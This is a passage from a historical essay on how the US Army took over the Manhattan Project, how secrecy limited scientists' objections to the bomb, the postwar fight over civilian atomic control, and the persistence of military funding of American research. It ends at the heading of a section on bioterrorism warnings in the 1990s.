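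Under their plan, the Corps of Engineers, the Army's construction branch, took over process development, engineering design, the purchase of materials and the choice of sites, with $54 million of the proposed 1943 budget. The OSRD kept university research and pilot plants, with about $30 million. In *The Manhattan Project*, Gosling judges that scientists played a supporting role from then on in what had become a construction enterprise.

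The Corps set up the Manhattan District for the work in August. On September 17 the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole effort. Six days later the president's policy advisers created a Military Policy Committee to plan research, production and strategy. Bush chaired it, with Conant as his alternate, and the other members were an Army general and a Navy admiral. Groves carried out its decisions. Bush hoped the committee would give scientists better access to decisions than they had over the summer, when the Army and the OSRD ran parallel organizations. He kept considerable formal authority, but the armed forces held two of the three seats, and Groves had the staff, the land and daily command.

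Sources date the end of the handover differently because it happened in stages. According to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*, by December 1942 the program was far enough along for the Army to take full responsibility, and the OSRD began closing its contracts so the Army could replace them with its own. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* dates the transfer of the research contracts to May 1, 1943, when the OSRD's formal connection with uranium ended. The scientists' executive committee was never dissolved, but it met for the last time that September.

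According to the Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development*, the bomb project received $0.5 million under the NDRC, $14.6 million under the OSRD and $2.2 billion under the Manhattan District, so the Army controlled more than 99 percent of the money. These figures exaggerate how much control the scientists lost, since factories cost far more than research no matter who builds them. Much of the Army's money also went on to companies and universities, though these now answered to Groves.

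### Why the Army got the project

The need for builders is the most obvious reason the government chose the Army, but it cannot fully explain the choice. The OSRD placed research contracts and had never built anything like the plants Conant was describing, while construction was the Corps of Engineers' regular work. The government also had civilian builders, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, which was putting up large dams in the same state where Groves would build his first plants.

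The project also had to compete for materials. In wartime, officials ranked every program by urgency, and suppliers of goods such as steel and copper had to fill orders in that sequence. According to the Manhattan District's own history of its *General Priorities Program*, the project depended on both the War Production Board, a civilian agency, and a joint Army and Navy board. Groves obtained a better rating within two days of his appointment. In its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), published by the National Security Archive, the Military Policy Committee warned that without the highest priorities, delays might make the project pointless for the current war.

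The Army also had money available. The committee now estimated the total cost at about $400 million, of which $85 million had already come from construction funds that the Chief of Engineers controlled. The members wanted Roosevelt to ask Congress for the remaining $315 million in 1943.

Secrecy was the only condition that Roosevelt himself set. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an important factor in the transfer was that project leaders believed the Army was best prepared to enforce a "foolproof system of security" in wartime. Gosling attributes the choice of one of the armed forces to the need for security, and the choice of the Corps of Engineers in particular to its skill in construction. That explanation seems right, and securitization theory would predict the weight given to secrecy.

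The Army's security measures did not stop Soviet espionage. Army agents found no German or Japanese spies in the project, but Soviet agents obtained information from the laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago, and their best sources were at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico. Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, knew of the bomb before most members of Congress did. Groves's counterintelligence staff did not learn of the leaks at Los Alamos until the late summer of 1945.

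### Need to know

Compartmentalization is the practice of telling each person only what the job requires. The NDRC adopted this practice, often associated with Groves, in June 1940, two years before the Army had any part in running the project. The NDRC expected to work mainly for the Army and Navy, so it wrote security rules to match theirs. Its committees had to classify sensitive papers, obtain clearances for employees and keep information in strict compartments. According to the Department of Energy, the ban on foreign-born members of the Uranium Committee was also a concession to Army and Navy views. Bush had independence in choosing research, but he had accepted the armed forces' rules about who could know of it.

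Under Groves, compartmentalization spread from the laboratories to nearly every other part of the project. Managers split up the blueprints of the production plants so that nobody could infer the whole from a part. They ordered equipment on condition that no company make and assemble an item in the same place, and divided orders for raw materials among many suppliers. The District's regulations called for small teams whose members could not inspect or discuss the work of others. In June 1943 Groves, Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, agreed on which individuals could exchange information between Chicago and Los Alamos and which subjects they could not discuss.

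Many scientists hated compartmentalization. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, complaining that working under it was like doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed the separation of uranium-235 by eighteen months. His figure is a guess at how fast the work would otherwise have gone, and he had quarreled with Groves for years. But calmer people worried too. Compton asked at the end of 1942 for more scientists to be free of the restrictions, and Richard Tolman, who was advising Groves, thought the 1943 rules might prove too strict.

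The rules also limited who could object to the bomb. Many employees did not know they were helping to build one, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), so they had no reason to protest. Those who did know could discuss it only with other cleared people. If they raised a concern with an outsider, they broke security rules, and officials could respond to the breach without addressing the concern.

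In September 1944, Roosevelt and Vannevar Bush treated scientists' concerns about the bomb's future as a security matter. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, had told Roosevelt that he was worried about what would happen to the secret project after the war, and had urged him to see the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. Bohr wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and seek cooperation before an arms race began. In *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), Bush wrote that Roosevelt was "very much disturbed in regard to security" and wanted to know whether Bohr was trustworthy and how Frankfurter had heard of the project. Bush told him that some "disgruntled" physicists had once talked to outsiders to try to enforce their own ideas, but that he had seen no recent sign of it. Bush seems to have known Bohr's proposal only at second hand. He recorded it as a plan for the British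 and Americans to keep the peace by controlling atomic energy, which was nearly the opposite of what Bohr wanted.

### The memos of September 1944

By then Bush was also a critic. He and Roosevelt had discussed postwar control as early as October 9, 1941, without result. In December 1942 the Military Policy Committee told the policy group that atomic energy raised questions of international relations "of the greatest gravity" and asked for the president's instructions. On September 19, 1944, Bush and Conant wrote to Secretary of War Stimson that the United States could not keep the secret for long and should plan to release selected information.

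Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, had just rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control. They did so in a short private agreement signed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, which the Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Roosevelt showed the agreement to none of his advisers.

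When Roosevelt called Bush in on September 22, Bush worked out roughly what had happened. He disagreed, but did not feel able to argue against a British partnership in front of Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell. He told Stimson his objections three days later. In the *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), also in the Atomic Archive, Bush reports saying that an Anglo-American monopoly might drive the Soviet Union to build its own bomb in secret and lead to a clash "say 20 years from now". Stimson mostly agreed, but doubted that he could hold the president's attention long enough to explain the problem. He asked Bush and Conant for a brief statement.

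Bush and Conant gave their proposal to Secretary of War Henry Stimson on September 30, 1944. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005), a collection of declassified papers, summarizes their warnings about hydrogen bombs, the limits of secrecy and a global arms race. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps toward International Control*, they thought the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years. They wanted all countries to exchange scientific information freely through an international organization, whose inspectors could enter every atomic laboratory, factory and military facility in the world. Those inspections would have included American sites, limiting what the United States could do in secret.

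Neither Bush nor Stimson ever sent it to Roosevelt, who died the following April. Bush had succeeded in 1940 by approaching the president privately, but Roosevelt had now agreed on a policy with Churchill, and Bush would not take a secret matter to Congress or the press, so he looked for an indirect route. In October he wrote to Conant about the long-term control of biological weapons, which he could discuss more openly. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Biological Warfare: Vannevar Bush's Entering Wedge* (2012) that the two men hoped to use the subject to test reactions to the rules they would recommend for the bomb.

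### After the German threat faded

Fear of a German bomb had started the project. In December 1942 the Military Policy Committee guessed that Germany might be as much as a year ahead, but admitted that the comparison was "nearly pure speculation". Groves later sent the Alsos mission to Europe to find out how far Germany had got. The Manhattan Project did not slow down even though the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded by November 1944 that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

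The war with Japan is part of the explanation. At Hyde Park, two months before Goudsmit reached his conclusion, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against the Japanese "after mature consideration". In April 1945 Groves told the new president, Harry Truman, that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". "Always" is an exaggeration, since the letters and reports of 1939–1941 were about Germany, but Japan was the only enemy left by the time a bomb was ready.

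American leaders also wanted the weapon for the years after the war. In 1942, nearly two years before the Alsos findings, the Military Policy Committee considered whether work should go on even if the fighting ended first. It concluded that if other nations were going to build atomic power plants, which could also produce explosives, the United States "must be one of those nations". In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), Groves gave two purposes for the bomb, to win the war sooner and to keep the country safer afterward by staying ahead. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, recalled in *Leaving the Bomb Project* that Groves said at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was reporting the sense of a private conversation long afterward, so the wording is uncertain. He left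 the project at the end of 1944, when he no longer believed in the German threat.

Very few other scientists left the project as Rotblat had. Some may not have known what he knew. The Chicago scientists who objected to using the bomb in June 1945 wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German work until the last day of the war in Europe, six months after Goudsmit's finding. Either the news had not reached them or they did not trust it. If compartmentalization kept it from them, secrecy helped preserve the fear of a German bomb that justified the work.

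The project therefore outlasted the German threat fairly easily. The nation was still what needed protection, and Japan and then the Soviet Union could replace Germany as the threat without any change in the plants, staff or budget.

### The Franck Report

In May 1945 Stimson formed an Interim Committee to advise Truman on the use of the bomb and on postwar policy. Two of its members, Bush and Conant, argued for free exchange of information under international control. Groves thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make secretary of state, wanted to keep the American lead and use it to make the Soviets easier to deal with. The committee leaned toward Byrnes's position. It also recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, preferably on a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. Conant had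 suggested that kind of target, even though he wanted international control.

When Arthur Compton told his staff at Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory about the committee's thinking, seven of them wrote a reply, with James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate in physics, as chairman. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, because the basic facts about fission were common knowledge and the country could not corner the world's uranium. A larger stockpile would not help much either, because American industry was concentrated in a few big cities and an enemy who feared being outnumbered might strike first. Only an international agreement could protect the country. They thought that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement needed, and that the arms race would start "not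 later than the morning after" the world learned of the weapon.

The Franck Report proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use it on Japan afterward, with international approval and perhaps after an ultimatum. The report also argued that if international control was hopeless and an arms race inevitable, the United States should delay the race for as long as possible by keeping quiet about the bomb, which would give other countries less reason to hurry.

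The scientists' case had more to do with national security than its reputation suggests. They wrote about danger to the rest of mankind, but most of their detail concerned what a few tons of atomic explosive could do to American cities. They agreed with Groves that the nation was in danger, but they thought the danger came from the weapon itself and the race to build it.

Franck carried the report to Washington on June 12. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), Compton attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives a quick victory would save. He also argued that without a wartime use the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would bring. On June 16 the Interim Committee's scientific panel of Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi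 and Lawrence advised that it could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", though it wanted to tell the main allies about the bomb before it was used.

Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the report, later compared the experience to living behind a "soundproof wall", but some of its arguments did get through. Historians are unsure whether Stimson read the report, but Burr's collection includes a memo of June 26 in which another assistant, George Harrison, summarized its main arguments for him. The Interim Committee had also taken up one idea that Franck's group shared with other scientists, that Truman should tell Stalin about the project before using the bomb. On July 24, Truman casually mentioned to Stalin a new weapon of unusual force, but said nothing about atomic energy or future talks. The report probably failed mainly because senior officials had already made up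 their minds and the most respected scientists on the project agreed with them. An army censor also softened the text, replacing a statement that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone" with a milder phrase about military tactics.

### Szilard's petition

Szilard, who had helped write the report, had already taken his own memorandum to Byrnes that spring, but Byrnes refused to pass it on to Truman. In early July Szilard circulated a petition asking the president not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war, and 59 people at the Chicago laboratory signed it. He then softened the text to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibility before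 deciding. Szilard and 69 others signed it on July 17.

At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee production site, another 67 people signed a petition before the military stopped its circulation on security grounds, because it implied that a usable weapon existed. Edward Teller had planned to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it, saying that scientists had no business applying political pressure.

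Groves insisted that Szilard's petition go through official channels. It went from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy, and then to Groves, who held it until August. Stimson's office then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. While the petition was circulating, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell looking for evidence to use against Szilard. After the war, someone in the project sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who found the lists, reasonably infers that officials used them for retaliation, though the lists carry no explanation. Few of the signers worked on weapons again, because some could not get a clearance and others did not want one.

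The petition would probably have failed even if it had reached Truman. The historian Barton Bernstein doubts that Truman ever questioned the assumption that he would use the bomb, and Stimson and Byrnes, who advised him, had already heard similar arguments. Groves's delay matters more as evidence of the Army's control, because the scientists' petition went through the same organization they wanted to restrain.

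### International control, 1945–1946

After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the argument became public, and the scientists finally had a government willing to negotiate. In September Stimson urged Truman to invite the Soviet Union into a partnership, warning in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that the two countries would otherwise enter "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character". In November Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

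Byrnes, now secretary of state, asked his deputy Dean Acheson to prepare an American position. Acheson's committee included Bush, Conant and Groves, and it relied on a panel of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Oppenheimer was the panel's leading scientist. The group gave Byrnes its report in March 1946. The consultants did not trust a simple ban enforced by inspectors, because the same plants could be used for power or for bombs, and a government could hide its intentions until the last moment. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any country that seized a plant would reveal its plans at once, which would give others time to respond. The United States would give up its monopoly in stages.

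Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. Under his version, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only after the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered that countries should first ban the weapons and destroy existing ones, and he refused to give up the veto. In July, while the talks continued, the US Navy tested two atomic bombs on old warships at Bikini Atoll. The United Nations commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

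Baruch's additions made it easier for the Soviets to refuse, but even the original plan asked Stalin to open his country to foreign managers and inspectors while only the Americans knew how to build a bomb. Stalin had already ordered a crash program. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step, and Nathan Sears treats the episode as a case of failed macrosecuritization. Bush and Conant had foreseen an arms race two years earlier. It is impossible to know whether an approach to Stalin in 1944 would have gone better, but finished American bombs would not yet have been a point of dispute.

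### Bush and Conant's bill and the scientists' revolt

The United States had to decide who would own the Manhattan Project in peacetime. In September 1944, Bush told Roosevelt that he and Conant had given Stimson their ideas on domestic control, and Roosevelt wanted a law while the war was still on. The Interim Committee later had two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, draft one. According to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, they started from Bush and Conant's proposal, modeled the new organization on the Manhattan Project, and gave very broad powers to a commission of five civilians and four military members.

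On October 3, 1945, Truman asked Congress to pass the May–Johnson bill quickly. Groves, Bush and Conant testified for it in the House, arguing that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic energy and that the proposed commission needed sweeping powers. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence thought the bill acceptable, but many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected to it. They had put up with military control of their research during the war and expected it to end. They particularly disliked the proposed penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for security violations.

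The scientists, who could now speak publicly, went to Washington, wrote to newspapers and lobbied Congress. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. Their protests slowed the bill in the House, Senator Arthur Vandenberg held it up in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support. On December 20 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement. Groves objected to its weak security provisions, the small role it gave the armed forces and its plan to keep the weapons in civilian hands. After months of hearings Congress passed an amended version, and Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946.

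The revolt succeeded where the Franck Report and the petition had failed, probably mainly because the scientists' audience had changed. In July 1945 a few officials controlled the whole question and could ignore a document. By October the bomb was public knowledge, and the scientists needed votes in Congress, where newspapers and voters had influence. They were also asking for less, since civilian control determined who managed the technology and did not require the country to give anything up.

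### What civilian control changed

Under the act, a new Atomic Energy Commission with five full-time civilian members took over the Army's plants, laboratories and bombs. A committee of scientists advised the commission, and a military committee consulted with it about weapons. Lilienthal became the commission's first chairman.

The scientists did not get the open science they had wanted. The act placed nearly all information about atomic weapons and the production of fissionable material in a new category, "restricted data", no matter who had discovered it. The maximum penalty for passing on such data with intent to injure the United States was death, compared with ten years in the May–Johnson bill. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied for complete civilian control, told reporters that the final bill was "terrible but not as bad as it might have been", according to The Harvard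 Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

The new commission did not limit the arsenal either. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the commission's first years, covers new weapon tests in the spring of 1948, new production plants and the start of work on the hydrogen bomb. The United States had about ten atomic bombs when Truman signed the act and more than a thousand by 1953. The civilians met requirements set by the armed forces. Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had campaigned for the McMahon bill, complained to Lilienthal in 1948 that the commission was reluctant to do anything that conservatives in Congress or the armed forces might find "unpalatable".

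Civilian control kept the weapons out of military custody for a while. Truman refused the armed forces' request for them in 1948, though they gained most of the stockpile during the 1950s. Civilian control also gave scientists an official way to object. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer and including Conant, unanimously opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. Unlike Szilard's petition, their advice reached the president. Truman overruled it in January 1950, and the civilian commission built the bomb.

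## How military funding of research continued after the war

Bush meant the OSRD to be temporary. In August 1944, a year before the fighting ended, he sent Roosevelt a plan for closing it, and he thought war agencies in general should not outlast the war. Yet in 1950 defense programs still accounted for about three-quarters of federal research spending, and academic physics depended almost entirely on money from the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission.

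### The OSRD's money and its contracts

By the end of March 1945, the OSRD had signed 2,196 contracts with 441 institutions, worth nearly $500 million. Bush gave Congress these figures that May, in hearings published as *Research and Development* (House Committee on Military Affairs, 1945). In *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat (2020) count 2,254 contracts over the agency's lifetime. They first valued the contracts at about $7.4 billion in modern dollars, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020). In a 2022 revision, they put the value at more than $9 billion.

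Estimates of the increase vary widely. According to the summary, the OSRD more than doubled the government's previous spending on scientific research, but according to the revision, it spent ten to a hundred times the prewar level. The two estimates probably count different things as research. Before the war, the federal government paid for very little research outside agriculture, and many academics preferred it that way because they feared that public money would distort their choice of subjects. At the height of the war, the government funded the work behind nearly one in eight American patents.

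The Office of Scientific Research and Development's contracts let scientists stay in their own laboratories, whereas in the First World War the government had pulled them out. This made the funding easy to continue, because another agency could take over a contract and keep the same people working in the same building. MIT closed its wartime radar laboratory and set up a Research Laboratory of Electronics to continue its work, as Physics Today's *Scientists, security, and lessons from the Cold War* recounts. The Air Force later paid for MIT's Whirlwind computer, which it needed for an air defense system.

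MIT, Harvard and the California Institute of Technology received nearly half of the OSRD's money, and each had a senior figure among the agency's leaders. Bush could answer that he had little time and chose the best laboratories, but some in Congress resented this concentration of funding.

### The Research Board for National Security

In April 1944 the secretaries of war and the navy convened forty senior officers and officials to discuss how to keep leading scientists working on weapons after the OSRD closed. According to *The Postwar Organization of Science*, from the National Academy of Sciences' history, they then appointed a committee under Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric. In September it recommended that Congress create a permanent, independent Research Board for National Security, made up half of officers and half of civilians. The committee expected Congress to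 be slow, so it also proposed a temporary board of the same name inside the Academy, funded by the Army and Navy. By February 1945 the temporary board was ready to start, with Karl Compton in charge and a first program estimated at $17 million.

Frank Jewett, the Academy's president, hoped that the temporary board would become permanent. In April Representative Andrew May introduced a bill to let Congress fund the board directly. The Army supported the idea, partly because it feared that an independent agency would weaken its authority over developing its own weapons. Most of the Navy's members on Wilson's committee had preferred an independent agency, since a future secretary could withhold money from a board that depended on the services for funding.

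Bush testified two weeks after Germany surrendered. He wanted the board as a stopgap and said that any successor to the OSRD should get its money directly from Congress and not be controlled by an organization with duties other than research. He argued that officers under pressure to produce weapons would neglect fundamental work, and that German science had lost its lead for this reason. He also told the committee that without permanent preparedness the country would be in "perpetual peril from a sudden, ruthless, and devastating aggression". This was clearly a securitizing move, with the nation as the referent object, but Bush named no future enemy.

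Representative Charles Clason was more worried about accountability. May's bill would have let a private body spend public money on weapons research without a government audit, and Clason asked whether the Academy would ever have to explain its plans to a legislative committee again. Bush agreed that government auditors should check the accounts.

The Budget Bureau had already made the same objection in private. Its director, Harold Smith, warned Roosevelt in March that the board would not be responsible to any part of the government, and Roosevelt barred the Army and Navy from funding it. In June Truman confirmed the ban and asked Bush to keep the OSRD going after the war. Bush refused, writing that if the Academy could not run the program, he would rather civilians left military research to the armed forces for a time, and Truman agreed.

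The board continued as an advisory body until the Comptroller General ruled that officers could not serve on it, and the services closed it in March 1946. Jewett thought the real reason for the closure was Truman's decision that the services should control any such board.

Smith and Clason had a good point about private control of public money, but the only government bodies ready to take over were the Army and the Navy, which had budgets, laboratories and staff. Bush's principle about war agencies also worked in their favor. He had argued for years for civilian control of military research, but at the decisive moment he chose to leave a gap rather than compromise, so the armed forces hardly had to argue for control.

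### Why the National Science Foundation came late

Bush was willing to accept a gap because he had a larger plan. In November 1944 Roosevelt had sent him a letter, which Bush helped draft, asking how the government should support science in peacetime. His answer, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, reached Truman in July 1945. Bush proposed a civilian National Research Foundation with divisions for medicine, the natural sciences and national defense, so that the same scientists would oversee long-range military research and the foundation's other research. A board of people from outside the government would choose the foundation's director.

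Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia, a critic of the OSRD, had been working on a rival plan since 1942. He disliked that contracts were concentrated in large companies and a few universities, and objected that many contractors kept the patents on publicly funded work. He wanted a foundation that would spread money around the country, make results freely available and answer to elected officials. Both plans called for a single civilian agency and included military research.

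Their supporters argued for five years, and Truman insisted on a politically appointed director. By the time Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, other agencies had taken over many of the OSRD's remaining contracts, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the civilian National Institutes of Health. The new foundation was largely what Bush had wanted, with scientists in charge and a focus on basic research, but its budget was small and it could not bring all federal research funding into one agency.

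The Office of Naval Research, which Congress created without opposition in the summer of 1946, took over much of the university research. It was an unusually liberal funder, and Physics Today's *Cold War science* reports that half of its research money went to nonmilitary work, mostly at universities. Scientists who had feared government direction could therefore accept Navy money and feel that little had changed. Congress also had less reason to hurry to create a civilian foundation while a military office was doing part of that foundation's job.

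### The defense share since 1949

Official figures for the conduct of research and development start in 1949. The table uses the federal budget's *Summary of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*, with the shares calculated from its totals.

| Fiscal year | Defense ($ million) | All federal research ($ million) | Defense share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 762 | 940 | 81% |
| 1950 | 772 | 1,054 | 73% |
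| 1953 | 1,553 | 1,848 | 84% |
| 1959 | 5,364 | 6,384 | 84% |
| 1966 | 7,097 | 14,918 | 48% |
| 1987 | 37,097 | 53,256 | 70% |
| 2001 | 44,147 | 80,089 | 55% |

The defense figures include atomic weapons work, but this barely affects the early shares. *Composition of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development* lists $688 million of the 1949 figure under the Defense Department and only $74 million under atomic energy. The defense share stayed between 73 and 84 percent throughout the 1950s. Defense spending kept rising in the 1960s, but its share fell because civilian research, above all the space program, grew much faster.

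The defense share was 53 percent in 2024, the latest year with final figures, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026). These figures cover budget authority and include buildings and equipment, so they are only roughly comparable with the older series. The preliminary share for 2025 was 51 percent. The president's proposal for 2026 would have raised it to 61 percent, mainly by cutting health research by more than a third while cutting defense research by about 3 percent.

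The Pentagon's own totals are larger because they include upgrades to weapons already in service. The *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) from the Department of War, until recently called the Defense Department, lists $143 billion for research, development and testing in 2025, $210 billion in 2026 and a request for $344 billion in 2027.

Military institutions still pay for a great deal of American technology, but they no longer pay for most of the open-ended science that Vannevar Bush wanted to protect. In 2024, defense programs received about 6 percent of federal funding for basic research, and health research received half.

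### Forman and Kevles on what the money did to physics

In the decade after the war, American defense agencies continued to fund research, at least in physics. Paul Forman's *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), which Kaiser (2020) explained in a lecture at MIT, reports that American funding for basic physics research grew 25-fold in about fifteen years from the eve of the war. Defense agencies provided 96 percent of the money for such research at universities in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, four years after Congress created the National Science Foundation. Forman counted the Atomic Energy Commission as a defense agency, which is reasonable because it made nuclear bombs, though it also paid for particle accelerators with no direct use in weapons.

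Forman argued that this money drew physicists toward techniques and devices that the armed forces could use, while they went on thinking of themselves as free. Stuart Leslie reached a similar view in a study of MIT and Stanford. He wrote that the needs of "the national security state" had set the pattern for engineering education at MIT (quoted in *Science policy and the Cold War*, 2017). *Physics Today* cites a later example from Benjamin Wilson, who traced the field of nonlinear optics to hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers.

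In *Cold war and hot physics*, Daniel Kevles describes defense agencies as the principal patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but argues that physics flourished and diversified under them. High-energy particle physics grew along with fields closer to weapons, such as microelectronics. In his account, physicists kept much of their own agenda and gained influence over the government's. From 1951 they had access to the White House through a Science Advisory Committee, which they used to help speed up the missile program.

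The two historians differ mainly over what physics would have been like with other patrons, which nobody can observe. Particle physics is Kevles's best evidence, because generals had no obvious use for it. But the armed forces wanted people as well as results. In 1944 Wilson's committee stated the aim as "keeping the country's outstanding scientists interested in military research", and a patron can achieve that while letting physicists choose their own problems. Kaiser shows that after the war the number of physics doctorates grew about twice as fast as the number in all fields combined. The physicists Phelps and Pollard wrote in *Physics, physicists, and security* (1956) that a high proportion of their colleagues' working hours over the previous fifteen years had been related in some way to national security.

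Later historians have moved away from the idea that funders determine findings. Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, cite a military-funded study of Soviet refugees that found the Soviet system more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. These historians seem right about findings, but Forman's claim was about which questions physicists asked, and his evidence for that holds up fairly well. Military funding probably affected which fields grew more than it affected their findings.

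### Where the OSRD's money had lasting effects

Gross and Sampat looked for lasting effects in patents. They divided the country into clusters, each combining a county with a field of technology, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. They measured each cluster's exposure to the war effort by the share of its patents from 1941 to 1948 that the OSRD had funded. They then compared patenting from 1930 to 1970 in clusters with high and low exposure, using an equation of this form:

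ln(patents) = β × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect + error

The cluster effect removes fixed differences between places and fields, and the year effect removes national trends. β can vary by year, so it shows when the more exposed clusters pulled ahead.

Before 1940, patenting followed parallel trends across the clusters. In those exposed to OSRD funding, it surged during the war, fell back when the war ended, and then rose sharply in the 1950s. A cluster with twice the OSRD share had about 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970, relative to prewar levels. The gains came entirely from counties that had been among the top 5 percent for patents before the war, and mostly from electronics. By 1970 American patenting had also grown over 50 percent more than foreign patenting in the fields where the OSRD had been most active.

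Continued military funding seems to explain little of the effect that the OSRD's money had on these clusters. Government-funded invention did grow quickly there after the war, and all of that growth was in defense. But when Gross and Sampat controlled for it, the OSRD effect hardly changed, and it was about as large in clusters that got little government money later. The wartime firms' own patents and patents that cited OSRD inventions didn't account for most of the gains either. New firms appeared and existing ones moved in, and Gross and Sampat conclude that the war created concentrations of skill that then attracted more skill.

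The OSRD did not place its contracts at random, so the study's conclusion depends heavily on those parallel trends before the war. The method also cannot measure how much the favored places grew at the expense of others, and patents are weak evidence of who chose the research. Still, the technology clusters lasted largely without military money, so the persistence of military funding needs a separate explanation.

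### The war or the Cold War

The institutions came mostly from the war. Officers and scientists were planning permanent military research in 1944, while the Soviet Union was still an ally, and Bush argued for it in 1945 without a particular rival in mind. Scientists had their own reasons to want it. The historian Michael Sherry, quoted in Science for the People's *Selling the Tree of Knowledge*, writes that Compton and others saw a chance to turn "a temporary windfall into permanent federal support". Congress created the Office of Naval Research while talks on international control of atomic energy continued.

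The Cold War had more to do with the amounts spent. Bush told the House committee that the new board would cost a very small fraction of what the OSRD was spending. Kevles argues that the Korean War drove research spending permanently higher, and the budget figures support his argument. Defense research spending doubled between 1950 and 1953 and was still at the 1953 level in 1955, two years after the armistice. Without a Soviet rival, the United States would probably have kept something like the Office of Naval Research and a few weapons laboratories, at a much lower cost.

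The First World War offers a rough comparison. Fortun and Schweber (1994), in *Scientists and the state*, argue that both wars showed governments the value of scientists, but that only the second changed science irreversibly. After 1918 the Army and Navy let their research decline. They had no rival like the Soviet Union, but they also lacked a network of university contractors and a success comparable to radar or the atomic bomb. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the Soviet rivalry from that of the wartime contractors and successes.

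The end of the Cold War is a better test of how much the spending depended on the Soviet threat. Adjusted for inflation, defense research outlays fell by about a fifth between 1989 and 1995, then leveled off well above their late-1970s level. By then the laboratories, contractors and program offices had operated for decades, and annual budgets could sustain them without a new emergency. This is close to what Bourbeau meant by routine practice entrenching a decision made in an emergency. Spending rose again after the terrorist attacks of 2001, and by 2005 it exceeded its Cold War peak.

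## How warnings of bioterrorism became a funded program after 2001

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, spent much of the 1990s asking the Pentagon to prepare for biological attacks on American civilians, but senior defense officials showed little interest. When the government later funded a large program, most of the money went to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the civilian department that runs medical research and public health.

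### The warnings of the 1990s

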